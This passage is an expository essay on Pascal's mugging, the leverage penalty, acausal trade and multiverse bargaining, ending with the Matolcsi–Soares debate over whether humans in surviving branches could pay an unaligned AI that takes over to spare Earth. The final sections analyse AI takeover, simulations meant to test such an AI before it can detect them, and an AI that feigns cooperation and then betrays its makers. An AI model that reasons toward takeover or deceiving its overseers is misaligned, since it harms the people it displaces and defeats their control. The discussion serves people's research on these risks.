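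Suppose the stranger says that your $5 will save a trillion people. If he is right, the universe contains at least a trillion people, and only one of them decides what happens to the rest. Someone who knew nothing except that she lived in that universe would have about one chance in a trillion of being the decider. So even if she were sure that such a universe existed, she could expect to save only

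10¹² × 10⁻¹² = 1

life by paying. If he had said a quadrillion, the answer would have been 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁵, which is also 1. He gains nothing by naming a larger number.

The argument still works if several people share the responsibility. Yudkowsky supposes that at most ten decisions settle any person's fate, and that each decision depends on at most ten people. A world with M inhabitants then has at most 100M links between a decider and someone whose fate she helps to decide. Anyone who helps to decide the fate of N people accounts for N of those links, so there are at most 100M/N such deciders. A randomly chosen inhabitant therefore has at most a 100/N chance of being one.

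A penalty of exactly 1/N isn't enough, because paying the stranger $5 would still save one life in expectation, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines a customer who haggles the price down to a penny. There are also infinitely many possible offers, and if each is worth one life, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity weighting. If the stranger's story takes 20 bits to describe, paying him saves about a millionth of a life in expectation, and the sum over increasingly complicated stories should converge.

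### Less probable, or less important?

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky then describes a multiverse in which this combined penalty would give the true frequencies. It follows his sharing rule, so simpler universes have more reality fluid, and each of a universe's N causal elements has an equal share. An element that can affect all the others therefore has only 1/N of its universe's fluid. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this multiverse exists. He told a sceptical physicist in the comments that he mainly wanted to show that the two penalties are consistent with each other.

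On another reading of the same arithmetic, the stranger's story is no less believable, but each person matters less when there are more of them. Dai had proposed something similar in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. He suggested discounting everyone by their measure, since people who believe in many worlds already give less weight to people in branches with less measure. The combined weight of the people a program generates would then be no greater than the program's own, however many there were.

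Yudkowsky asked whether his value would fall as the universe expanded and made him harder to locate, and whether it would rise if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at himself. Dai said yes to both, but noted that the expansion would affect everyone equally and that the arrow would also benefit people near Yudkowsky. He remained sceptical of his own proposal. Matolcsi's golden obelisks are a later version of the same problem.

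To compare the two readings, take a universe with a weight of 2^(−20) and a trillion inhabitants, all of whom one payment would save.

- If the penalty applies to belief, the chance of being the payer is 2^(−20) × 10⁻¹², and each life counts as 1. Paying is worth 2^(−20).
- If it applies to value, the universe keeps its weight of 2^(−20), and each life counts as 10⁻¹². Paying is again worth 2^(−20).

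Applying both would reduce the result by another factor of a trillion. Dai warned against this kind of double counting, which also raised the price of a £1 ticket to £4/5 in the case of the two copies.

### Evidence that can never be enough

The two readings differ when the stranger offers proof. If the penalty applies to belief, raising a claim from a probability of 1/N to even odds takes evidence that is about N times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds.

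| Claim | Prior probability | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| I decide the fate of a trillion people | 10⁻¹² | about 40 bits |
| I am one of 10¹¹ people on Earth who decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life | about 10⁻⁶⁸ | about 226 bits |
| I decide the fate of a googolplex people | one in a googolplex | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

Yudkowsky notes that human eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, which puts the first two amounts within reach but not the third. He puts the strongest evidence anyone could collect in a century at 10 to the power 10²⁶ to one, "at the absurdly most". Long before the evidence was strong enough, a random rearrangement of the person's neurons would be a more likely explanation for it than the claim being true.

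In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears open the sky when his victim refuses him. She now accepts that he may be a Matrix Lord, but she remains absolutely certain that he won't save a googolplex people. A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute shows her some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of data. She works out that if they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. She concludes that the equations must be wrong, because that would give people on Earth too much influence.

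The physics example seems to be a stronger objection to the penalty than the mugger example, because the only suspicious thing about the equations is how much good they would allow people to do.

Yudkowsky has two replies. The first is that the victim should pay even though she still thinks the man is lying. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier on his story than otherwise, the probability rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N, and paying is worth

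N × 10⁹/N = 10⁹

lives. Her payment now depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number he mentioned. Yudkowsky finds this better than ignoring the sky, but he is nervous about someone who hands over $5 while giving such a tiny probability to its doing any good.

Yudkowsky says that if he saw the fire, he would question the penalty. A person with sensible priors should almost never see evidence of ten billion to one for something she had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so if she does, her prior was probably wrong. The mugger objects that if the fire would change Yudkowsky's mind, he should already give the story a probability high enough for such evidence to make it believable, and N is large enough to outweigh even that small probability. Yudkowsky admits the inconsistency and blames it on limited computing power. In the same way, someone may give a theorem a 50% chance and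 then 91% after reading a helpful lemma, although the axioms haven't changed. But the mugger would have to produce the fire, not just describe it, to change Yudkowsky's mind.

A sensible person would probably behave this way, but it means the penalty protects her only until she sees something astonishing. Once she has abandoned her old prior, she needs another reason not to let N determine everything she does, and Yudkowsky concedes that this part of his proposal is underspecified.

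The second row of the table raises a further problem. A woman can see that she is on Earth and not in the far future, but not whether there will be a far future. Suppose that on one theory humanity will die out after 10¹¹ lives, each about a century long, and on another there will be 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. Everyone is an early human on the first theory, but only about one person in 10⁶⁹ is on the second. If she might have been any of these people, finding herself on Earth favours early extinction by 10⁶⁹ to one. This is the Doomsday Argument, and a participant in the 2007 discussion pointed out that anyone who builds Hanson's idea into a simplicity prior has to accept it.

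Counting causal elements instead of people seems to help here. A lifeless galaxy has causal elements too, so an Earth whose people die out makes up about the same share of its universe as an Earth whose people spread. But the penalty still applies to the dark energy equations if they describe a universe with vastly more causal elements.

### Pigs, dust specks and branches

The derivation assumed that the agent might have been any one of the N people. Michael Vassar, another participant in the 2007 discussion, asked what would happen if the mugger threatened to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. Yudkowsky replied, "Congratulations, you made my brain asplode." Suppose a world has ten people, each of whom owns a trillion pigs. If the agent could not have been one of the pigs, controlling a trillion of them is not improbable, since everyone in that world does.

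His later version includes the pigs, because they consist of causal elements. It would also cover a threat to keep the payer herself in pain for N years, since she makes her decision in only a few moments of that enormous life. But the penalty works only if a large amount of value always requires a large number of elements. If something with few elements could matter as much as a googolplex lives, the penalty would not reduce its importance.

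A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* tries to get around the penalty with a thought experiment about dust specks. A Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilization one after another. In each, he offers a few people the chance to pay $5 to keep one speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets the offer, so this much influence isn't especially rare. Yudkowsky's limit of ten decisions doesn't apply, because each person's eyes depend on an immense number of earlier choices.

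However, the objection works only if a single life can contain practically unlimited harm, which is a stranger assumption than the example makes it seem. If one person in a billion controls a googolplex specks, then over a long series of simulations the average person must have about a billionth of a googolplex specks at stake, which is more than an ordinary life could contain.

If every successor counts in full, quantum branching usually multiplies the payer's loss and the benefit to the people she might save by the same factor. Within a second, she has a huge number of successors, all $5 poorer, so k branches would turn her loss into 5k dollars. The people she might save would branch as well. Even if only her loss grew, the mugger could name a number much larger than k.

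Conservation of branch weight removes the factor, because her successors share her original weight, so their total weighted loss is still $5. Without conservation, an agent could make any good deed more valuable by delaying it until there were more branches.

### Changing the values instead

Another commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* calls the leverage penalty a "kludge", added because Yudkowsky's theory of belief and his theory of choice give absurd results when combined. Some critics add that he changed the wrong theory, because probabilities are supposed to fit the world, whereas utilities only have to express what someone wants. If paying the mugger comes out as the best choice, they think it makes more sense to reconsider the utilities than to become certain that the mugger is lying.

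*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends changing the probabilities. A reckless agent will give up a nearly certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that the alternatives are also bad, because an agent who isn't reckless must either be timid, refusing even tiny risks for enormously greater gains, or rank some options in a circle. The post takes it as obvious that one may refuse the mugger, and considers the most promising justification to be extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken. But it concedes that this would still permit some long shots, and that strong evidence might overcome the penalty.

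The critics usually object to linear utility, the assumption that saving N times as many lives is always N times as good. Suppose humanity can have 10¹⁰⁰ happy people for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² and a 90% chance of none. Under linear utility the gamble is ten times as good, but many people would refuse it and not think they were making a mistake.

An agent can avoid both this gamble and the mugger by putting a limit on value. Suppose the value of a universe with N happy people is

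B × N/(N + B)

where B is 10¹⁵. The first few lives count almost fully, but no number of people is ever worth more than 10¹⁵. A story with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ is then worth less than one life whatever number it contains, and the agent can believe in the hole in the sky. Someone who doesn't count exact copies has a natural limit already, since there are only so many different lives a human brain can have.

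The limit makes her choices depend on people she cannot affect. In an otherwise empty universe, she would rather save 10¹⁵ people for certain than have an even chance of saving 3 × 10¹⁵, because the first option is worth 0.5B and the second only 0.375B. If she then learns that 10²⁰ happy people live in distant galaxies, each extra life is worth much less, but the value of saving a group is now almost exactly proportional to its size. She should therefore switch to the gamble, which saves 1.5 × 10¹⁵ people on average, although nothing has changed for anyone she could save.

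## Setting the terms of a bargain between agents in different worlds

An agent who cares about other worlds usually can't change anything in them, but people who live there can, and some of them may care about her world. In acausal trade, two such agents each do something the other wants, although neither can check that the other has kept the deal. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* page calls the idea speculative. The bargain that Matolcsi hoped his future self would honor is one example of such a trade.

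### Trading without contact

In an acausal trade, each agent must have something to offer, care about what happens in the other's world, and work out what the other wants. Each must also predict how the other's choice depends on her own. If A expects B to help her whatever she does, or never to help her, she has no reason to help B. She has a reason only if B will help her when she helps B, and not otherwise. Both must also be willing to do their part when nobody could punish them for skipping it, much like the people who pay Omega.

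Agents could meet the prediction condition in two ways. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses "acausal trade" for bargains in which the agents simulate each other, and "evidential cooperation in large worlds" for cases where they simply reason alike. When agents reason alike, A's decision to help is evidence that others who think like her are deciding to help too. Treutlein thinks humans might manage this, but probably not mutual simulation. He doesn't see a sharp line between the two, because A still has to predict what a similar but not identical agent would do in a different situation, while that agent is trying to predict what she would do.

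In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) explains cooperation between like-minded reasoners with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike and can't communicate each get a letter asking them to reply C or D. Anyone who replies C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who replies D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player ends up $5 richer by replying D than by replying C. But if all twenty reply C, they get $38 each, compared with $5 each if they all reply D.

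Suppose that replying C raises a player's probability that each of the others also replies C by q. She then expects to receive $38 × q more from them, which is more than $5 if q is above about 13%. A follower of causal decision theory would still reply D, because her letter doesn't affect anyone else's.

In a large enough universe, Oesterheld argues, many agents think about such cases as we do but have different values, so we are in effect playing this game with them. In his simplest calculation, n agents make perfectly matching decisions. Each can produce a benefit s for her own values, or a benefit t for each of k agents picked at random. If they all help others, each has a k/n chance of receiving help from any one of the n agents, so she expects

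n × (k/n) × t = k × t

She should therefore help others whenever k × t is greater than s. She gives her own values no priority, and it doesn't matter whether the agents she helps could ever help her. This result assumes that all the agents are in the same position and that their worlds are equally important. If the worlds have different measures, the agents need an exchange rate.

### How measure sets the exchange rate

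Suppose A controls a world of measure 0.8 and B controls one of measure 0.2. Each world has 100 hectares of empty land. A wants orchards and B wants meadows, and both care about the two worlds in proportion to their measure:

- U_A = 0.8 × (orchards in A's world) + 0.2 × (orchards in B's world)
- U_B = 0.8 × (meadows in A's world) + 0.2 × (meadows in B's world)

Without a deal, A plants orchards on all her land and gets 80, while B sows meadows on all of hers and gets 20. Suppose A turns x hectares into meadow, and in return B turns y hectares into orchard. A's utility changes by −0.8x + 0.2y, and B's by 0.8x − 0.2y. These changes add up to zero, so no exchange can help both if they value land linearly and agree on the measure.

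A deal becomes possible if B badly wants something in particular. Suppose one hectare of A's world is the last nesting ground of a rare bird, and B cares about it as much as about ten hectares of meadow in the same world. Leaving it alone costs A 0.8. Each hectare of orchard in B's world is worth 0.2 to her, so the lowest price she will accept is

0.8 / 0.2 = 4

hectares, which is the ratio of the measures. Saving the birds is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to B, who will therefore pay up to 40 hectares. B's low measure makes her land worth little as payment, but it doesn't prevent a deal.

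### Measure and bargaining weight in one plan

If A and B follow a joint plan, they can choose whatever maximizes

b_A × Σ m(w) u_A(w) + b_B × Σ m(w) u_B(w)

where m(w) is the measure of world w, u_A(w) and u_B(w) are how good events in that world are for A and for B, and b_A and b_B are their bargaining weights. Measure appears only inside the sums, and the bargaining weights only outside them.

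Measure cancels out when deciding how to use a single hectare. In A's world, an ordinary hectare adds 0.8 × b_A to the total as orchard and 0.8 × b_B as meadow, so only the bargaining weights matter. If they are equal, the plan saves the birds, because ten is more than one, but the use of all the other land doesn't affect the total. Equal weights therefore don't determine how many hectares are given in exchange, since any number from 4 to 40 gives the same total.

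If the bargaining weights equalled the measures, 0.8 and 0.2, B would do better to refuse the bargain. The birds would still be safe, because 0.2 × 10 is more than 0.8 × 1, but every other hectare in both worlds would become orchard, including all 100 of B's own. She would gain 8 from the birds and lose 20 from her meadows. Her world's low measure already makes her land worth less in the bargain, and using that measure as her weight counts it against her a second time.

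### How to choose the bargaining weights

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason to choose the plan using a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Suppose the agents want a common standard that never ranks one prospect below another if every agent likes the first at least as much. If the standard also obeys the usual axioms of expected utility, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of their utilities, with no negative weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows one agent to have all the weight.

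Treutlein adds that the agents generally all have to use the same weights, or they will miss chances to benefit everyone. Say A counts her own utility double when she makes decisions in her world, and B does the same in hers. If both have smoothly diminishing returns, A will stop helping B when giving B 2 more units would mean losing 1 herself, and B will stop helping A at the same rate of exchange. If each then helped the other a little more, both would give up 1 unit and receive 2. Oesterheld uses similar reasoning to argue that an agent who favors her own values in the compromise loses by it, since those who reason like her will favor theirs.

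Choosing impartial weights is harder, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of B's utilities by 100 leaves her preferences the same but gives her a hundred times the influence on the sum. A common solution is to rescale each agent's utilities so that her worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who accepted this kind of compromise with a beggar would spend half her money on the beggar's wishes and get little back.

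Another proposal is to scale utilities so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes, which under certain assumptions gives everyone equal voting power. Treutlein describes a case where this also fails. One agent can give up 1 unit of utility so that another gains 3, and the second can do nothing for her in return. The two utilities already have the same variance, so the rule requires the first agent to make the sacrifice. An altruist might agree to this, but the first agent would gain nothing for herself from the trade.

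Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that everybody expects the same gain from the compromise. He admits that this is underspecified, partly because comparing gains again requires a common unit. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. If B pays y hectares for the birds, the product is

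(0.2y − 0.8) × (8 − 0.2y)

This is largest when y is 22, and each agent then gains 3.6. The outcome maximizes the weighted sum when the bargaining weights are equal, even though A's world has four times the measure of B's.

The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, because doubling one agent's gains doubles every product and leaves their order the same. Treutlein also thinks it is simple enough to be an obvious choice for agents who can't communicate. He acknowledges that this is a guess about psychology, and that economists may favor the solution partly because Nash was famous and proposed it first. Those reasons might not lead agents in a distant world to the same solution, since their history of economics would be different.

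Copying causes trouble in bargaining too. If three agents divide a surplus and two of them have exactly the same goal, the Nash solution gives that goal two thirds of the surplus. An agent might therefore improve her terms by sending a copy of herself to the negotiations. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a version that prevents this, in which the parties are types of agent. It raises each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability, then multiplies the results. Splitting one type into two with the same options and preferences divides the probability between them, so the outcome stays the same.

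This is the best case in this literature for letting something like measure affect bargaining power. Treutlein gives an example with two types, whose prior probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and diminishing returns for both. Without cooperation, the common type expects a utility of 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. Harsanyi and Selten's version raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39, whereas equal bargaining powers would give about 0.88 and 0.48. The common type gets better terms because it is common, but the rare type still gains. It might not gain if prior probabilities were used directly as weights in a sum of utilities.

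The right weights may also depend on when the agents choose them. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each get a remote control for a cake machine tomorrow. The machine will make only strawberry or only vanilla, and they don't yet know which. The first agent values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the second the reverse. Each will be able to send one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If both flavors are equally likely, their prospects today are as follows:

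- With no deal, each keeps her own cake and expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.
- If they wait to learn the flavor and then send each other cake, each expects (2.4 + 1.2)/2 = 1.8.
- If they agree today to send everything to whoever prefers the flavor, the winner gets 2.2 cakes worth 4.4 and the other gets nothing, so each expects 2.2.

The last deal is the best beforehand, but if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the first agent has to give away cake and gets nothing in return. Oesterheld thinks she should still give it away, which amounts to applying the updateless rule to bargaining weights.

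### When the partners disagree about the measure

Disagreement about the weights can make a trade possible where there was none. Suppose there are no birds to consider, and A gives each world a weight of 0.5 while B still gives 0.8 to A's world and 0.2 to her own. A will give up one hectare of her land for anything more than one hectare of B's. B will give up anything less than four hectares in return, because a meadow in A's world is worth four times as much to her as one in her own. Both gain if B gives up between one and four hectares for each hectare A gives up.

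The Nash solution sets the exchange rate at 1.6 hectares of orchard per hectare of meadow. B turns all 100 of her hectares into orchard, and A turns 62.5 of hers into meadow. By each agent's own weights, A's utility rises from 50 to 68.75 and B's rises from 20 to 50.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a general result that explains this pattern. Two players with different beliefs have to agree on a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, with each judging by her own beliefs. Critch shows that under an efficient policy, each player's weight has to change as the machine makes observations:

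new weight ∝ old weight × probability the player gave to the observation

The plan shifts towards the interests of whichever player predicted events better. If the two players have the same beliefs, the weights on their interests change by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With equal weights that never change, the robot always halves the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. But suppose it gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each of them then expects

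0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

so both prefer this policy to getting 20 for certain. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob. Giving her everything scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving the cake scores only 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.

The policy works like a bet and has the usual weakness of bets between people who can't both be right. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from a cake worth at most 40 to them. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect them to get 15 each and would advise them to share.

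The same arithmetic applies to A and B, with "this is A's world" in place of the observation. In A's world, A's bargaining weight is multiplied by 0.5 and B's by 0.8, so with equal starting weights, all of A's land becomes meadow. In B's world the factors are 0.5 and 0.2, so all of B's land becomes orchard. This plan is efficient, but A gains nothing because she swaps 100 hectares for 100 that she values equally. To reach the Nash solution, A has to start with 1.6 times B's weight. Their weights are then equal in A's world, so the plan can divide the land there. Critch's result determines how the weights should change but not their starting values, and he points out that a policy that serves only one player is also efficient.

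Whether A has made a good deal depends on what measure is. If measure is a fact, and B is right about it, A gave up 62.5 × 0.8 = 50 for 100 × 0.2 = 20. B has profited from A's mistake, just as Alice would profit from Bob's if the cake looked red. If the weights express how much each agent cares, neither has made a mistake, and each gets more of what she wants in the world she cares about more than the other agent does. The complaint about bets between people who can't both be right then doesn't apply.

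Critch's players also have to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He notes that they may have reasons to lie about their beliefs, and that a player who thinks the other has better evidence might want to buy that evidence instead of betting. Agents in separate worlds can't lie to each other or buy evidence from each other directly, but each still has to guess what the other thinks.

### What happens without a deal

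The Nash solution measures gains from a fallback, the outcome if the agents fail to agree. People in ordinary bargaining know roughly what will happen if they walk away, but in evidential cooperation nobody makes an offer or walks away, so the fallback is unclear. The obvious candidate is that each agent pursues only her own goals, which was the fallback for A and B above.

Another candidate comes from Nash, who let the parties choose their fallbacks to get better terms. Suppose B can do damage in her own world, without losing anything herself, that A would mind as much as losing 25 hectares of orchard there. Weighted by measure, this is a loss of 5 to A. If B threatens to do it unless they agree about the birds, the Nash solution lowers what she gives A from 22 hectares to 9.5. Compared with having no deal and no threat, A gains only 1.1, while B gains 6.1. The low measure of B's world makes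 her threats weaker, but she can compensate by threatening more damage.

Threats can make an agent worse off than if nobody cooperated. In an example of Treutlein's, two players get 3 each if they both pursue their own interests. If threats determine the fallback, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such threats, and he expects threats to matter even less in evidential cooperation, where nobody makes any. But he leaves the question open, because an agent who reasons about a hypothetical negotiation may conclude that it would involve threats.

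An agent might also prefer a smaller group. Treutlein imagines three agents who each get 3 on their own. The first two can get 5 each by cooperating. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third has little to offer them. The first two would do better to leave the third out, but they can't discuss this, and in a universe full of potential partners each would have to guess which group the others had chosen.

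Using the outcome without cooperation as the fallback makes this problem worse. When two agents start to cooperate, they may stop doing something that happened to benefit a third. Treutlein describes a case where every deal that no group would want to leave makes somebody worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He takes this as strong evidence against that fallback. He proposes instead to set a group's fallback by assuming that the agents left out will make, among themselves, the efficient deal that is worst for the group.

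### Partners nobody has met

A and B each knew exactly what the other wanted and would do. Suppose instead that when either does her part, her probability that the other does too rises by only q. In the deal about the birds, A will now ask for at least 4/q hectares, because she may get nothing for her sacrifice. B will offer at most 40q hectares, because doing her part may not save the birds. At q = 0.5, the range of possible deals shrinks from between 4 and 40 hectares to between 8 and 20. Below about q = 0.32, A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, so there is no deal.

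Doubt about whether the partner exists has a similar double effect, which Armstrong pointed out in earlier work on acausal trade. Each side offers less, because her help may reach nobody, and then discounts the smaller help she expects in return. Treutlein models this with two types of agent that are equally common overall, but where each agent thinks others are likely to be of her own type. The gains depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish. His formulas give these gains over no cooperation:

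| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Value grows with the square root of resources | Value grows with the logarithm of resources (a billion units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With logarithmic returns, a small share of a large stock of resources is worth nearly as much as all of it, so agents can still gain a lot from unlikely partners. These figures assume that all agents share the same prior over types. Treutlein warns that without this assumption the gains could shrink further or the whole analysis could fail.

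Nobody knows what most of the partners would want, either. Oesterheld suggests inferring their values from what biological and cultural evolution tend to produce, and favoring actions that many value systems would approve of. Until somebody knows more about those values, precise bargaining weights would add little to such rules of thumb.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of this work, but according to CLR's *Overview* of the field, it is not currently a priority for the group. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea should change what people do. He thinks an agent's decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share her values than with those of agents who don't.

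If he is right, a decision to cooperate could be evidence of a net loss for the cooperator's own values. Suppose a thousand distant agents share a woman's values and another thousand don't, and each agent can produce 3 units of what the other group wants by giving up 1 unit of what its own group wants. If her decision to help raises the chance that each like-minded agent helps by 90 percentage points, but raises the chance for each of the others by only 10, she should expect her values to lose 900 units and gain 300. To avoid a net loss, her decision would have to raise the chance for each of the others by at least 30 points.

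Oesterheld argues that our decisions about whether to cooperate correlate with those of agents who have different values, because how well someone reasons is largely independent of what they want. But two people can reason equally well about whether to compromise and still reach different conclusions, because one has more to gain from compromising.

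## The dispute over whether surviving humans could pay an AI in another branch

The longest argument about a specific bargain across worlds concerns an AI that takes over and doesn't care about people. The usual example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and would turn Earth into them. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi argues that this AI could have a reason to leave Earth alone. Humans in other branches may have aligned their AI, meaning that it shares their aims. If those humans are willing to pay the paperclip AI to spare Earth in its own branch, it could gain more from sparing Earth than from using it.

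### Ten planets for one

Suppose humans align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and settle much of the universe with its help. Matolcsi proposes that they use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over.

When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. To earn its reward, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do so before it becomes clever enough to test whether its world is real. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, it can expect at most a computer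 to run on.

An AI that takes over our world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it would lose one planet if its world is real and gain ten if its world is simulated. Matolcsi thinks this amounts to an acausal trade and is easier to reason about in terms of simulations. Despite his title, he says that there is no trick. People in lucky branches would give up planets to save people in unlucky ones, and would give up more planets than they saved. He agrees that a total utilitarian should turn the deal down, but he would accept it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

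### What Soares had argued

Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) had disputed the idea that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would share the universe with its makers out of a general spirit of cooperation. He argued that such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips, so the other side's choice has to depend on the AI's choice.

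Suppose people have the AI locked up, inspect its code, and guess that it has a 50% chance of giving them half the universe if they release it. They expect a quarter of the universe, which seems better than their other options, so they let it out. But they would have made the same guess about an AI that planned to betray them, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that shared. People who could reliably tell an AI that would share from one that would betray them would understand AI well enough to build one that was on their side from the start.

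Soares also considered a deal in which humans might ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use their half to simulate the AI and reward it. If the reward is 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 of a universe by cooperating and 1 by refusing. If the humans instead promise to make its simulated copies miserable when it refuses, that is a threat, and he expects a sensible AI to ignore threats to avoid attracting more.

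Matolcsi agrees with most of this but thinks it doesn't apply to his proposal. He asks for one planet and offers more than one in return. The payment comes from branches where humans succeeded without the AI's help, so humans aren't paying the AI with its own property. He also wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed, which makes the offer hard to describe as a threat.

A reader had raised almost the same idea under Soares's post, asking whether neighboring branches where humans succeed could pay. Soares thought the survivors would struggle to identify which AI had killed their counterparts, since one AI might want paperclips and another might want giant gold obelisks. He said they might still spend some stars on a mixture of likely goals, in exchange for an asteroid's worth of room for humans in many places, but thought this looked "pretty dicey".

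### The price of sparing Earth

In his first reply to Matolcsi, Soares assumed that humans were asking for far more than a planet. After Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out the mistake, Soares described the offer as an exchange. Surviving humans spend a fraction of their universe on the AI's goals, the AI spends a smaller fraction of its universe on theirs, and the ratio depends on how much "magical-reality-fluid-or-whatever" each side has. That ratio is the usual exchange rate between worlds of different measure, with squared amplitude as the measure.

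Let s be the measure of the branches where humans succeed, and suppose the AI takes over in all the rest. Sparing Earth costs it a fraction c of its resources, and the survivors pay it a fraction y of theirs. If it wants paperclips in every branch and values each one equally, it gains from the deal when

s × y > (1 − s) × c

The planet is a negligible part of c. Matolcsi thinks delay may be a larger part, because the fastest way to start settling space could be to turn all of Earth into a factory. Ord estimates that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe moves permanently out of reach each year. Aliens expanding towards us could take more, but if they were common, they would probably have reached Earth by now. Matolcsi therefore estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach.

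He also suggests picturing the universe as divided equally among the people alive today. With eight billion owners, the price at c = 10⁻⁸ works out as follows:

| Measure of branches where humans succeed | Share of their resources they must pay | Number of people who must give up everything they own |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | a hundred-millionth | 80 |
| One in a thousand | about a hundred-thousandth | about 80,000 |
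| One in a million | about 1% | about 80 million |
| One in a billion | about ten times all they have | more than exist |

If humans survive in a thousandth of reality, the deal takes few enough resources that a small minority of them could fund it. If they survive in a billionth, nobody could fund it, however generous. Soares agreed with the principle behind this calculation. If humans survive in 1/X of reality and offer 1/Y of their universe, the offer is worth taking as long as 1/(X × Y) is more than the share of its own universe the AI would give up by sparing the humans there.

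Surviving humans would not have to pay every possible kind of AI in every branch. One commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify which AI has taken over, which would mean about 10³⁰ kinds to pay, far too many for one civilization. Matolcsi answered that each surviving branch can use a quantum lottery to choose one kind to pay. An AI that takes over in one 10³⁰th of the losing branches then gets paid in one 10³⁰th of the winning ones, so the two factors cancel. This works if the lottery gives each kind of AI roughly the odds it had of being built.

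### A whole universe for one star

Soares thought the measure of success might be far below one in a billion. He asked how many quantum events with even odds would have had to go differently for humans to succeed in a branch where they fail. Each such event halves the measure of the surviving branches, so 75 of them leave 2⁻⁷⁵ of the original measure, or about one part in 4 × 10²². That is roughly one star's share of the reachable universe, so survivors who traded away everything they had could secure only a single star for the humans in branches where humanity failed.

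If sparing Earth loses the AI a hundred-millionth of the universe, the offer fails at 27 coin tosses instead of 75, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million and the required payment would exceed everything the survivors own. The figure of 75 applies only if the AI can leave people a star without losing any time.

People who work on AI safety often give humanity a much better chance than this, but Soares said that they were describing their own uncertainty. Someone who thinks humans have a 20% chance may mean either of two things:

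- Chance will decide the matter, and humans will succeed in 20% of the branches that start from here. An AI that takes over then faces survivors with a quarter of its measure, and they can buy Earth for four hundred-millionths of what they own.
- The matter is practically decided already, but nobody knows which way. There is a 20% chance that aligning an AI is easy enough for humans to succeed almost everywhere, and an 80% chance that it's so hard that they fail almost everywhere. An AI that takes over has probably learned that it was hard, and that hardly anyone survived to pay it.

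Soares suspected that the second description was closer to the truth. The difficulty of alignment depends partly on facts of computer science, which, like the digits of π, are the same in every branch. If those facts make alignment hard, there is no branch where it was easy. The AI could then count on payment from the "easy" case only if it gave weight to an impossible world. One commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that the trade should work even without a multiverse, provided that the agents are updateless and start from reasonable weights. Whether the AI would reason this way depends on its decision theory, not on squared amplitude.

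### Near branches and distant ones

Matolcsi objected that the survivors needn't have split off from us recently. He asked why the relevant measure should be humanity's chance as of today rather than as of 200 years ago. Soares replied that going further back creates a different problem.

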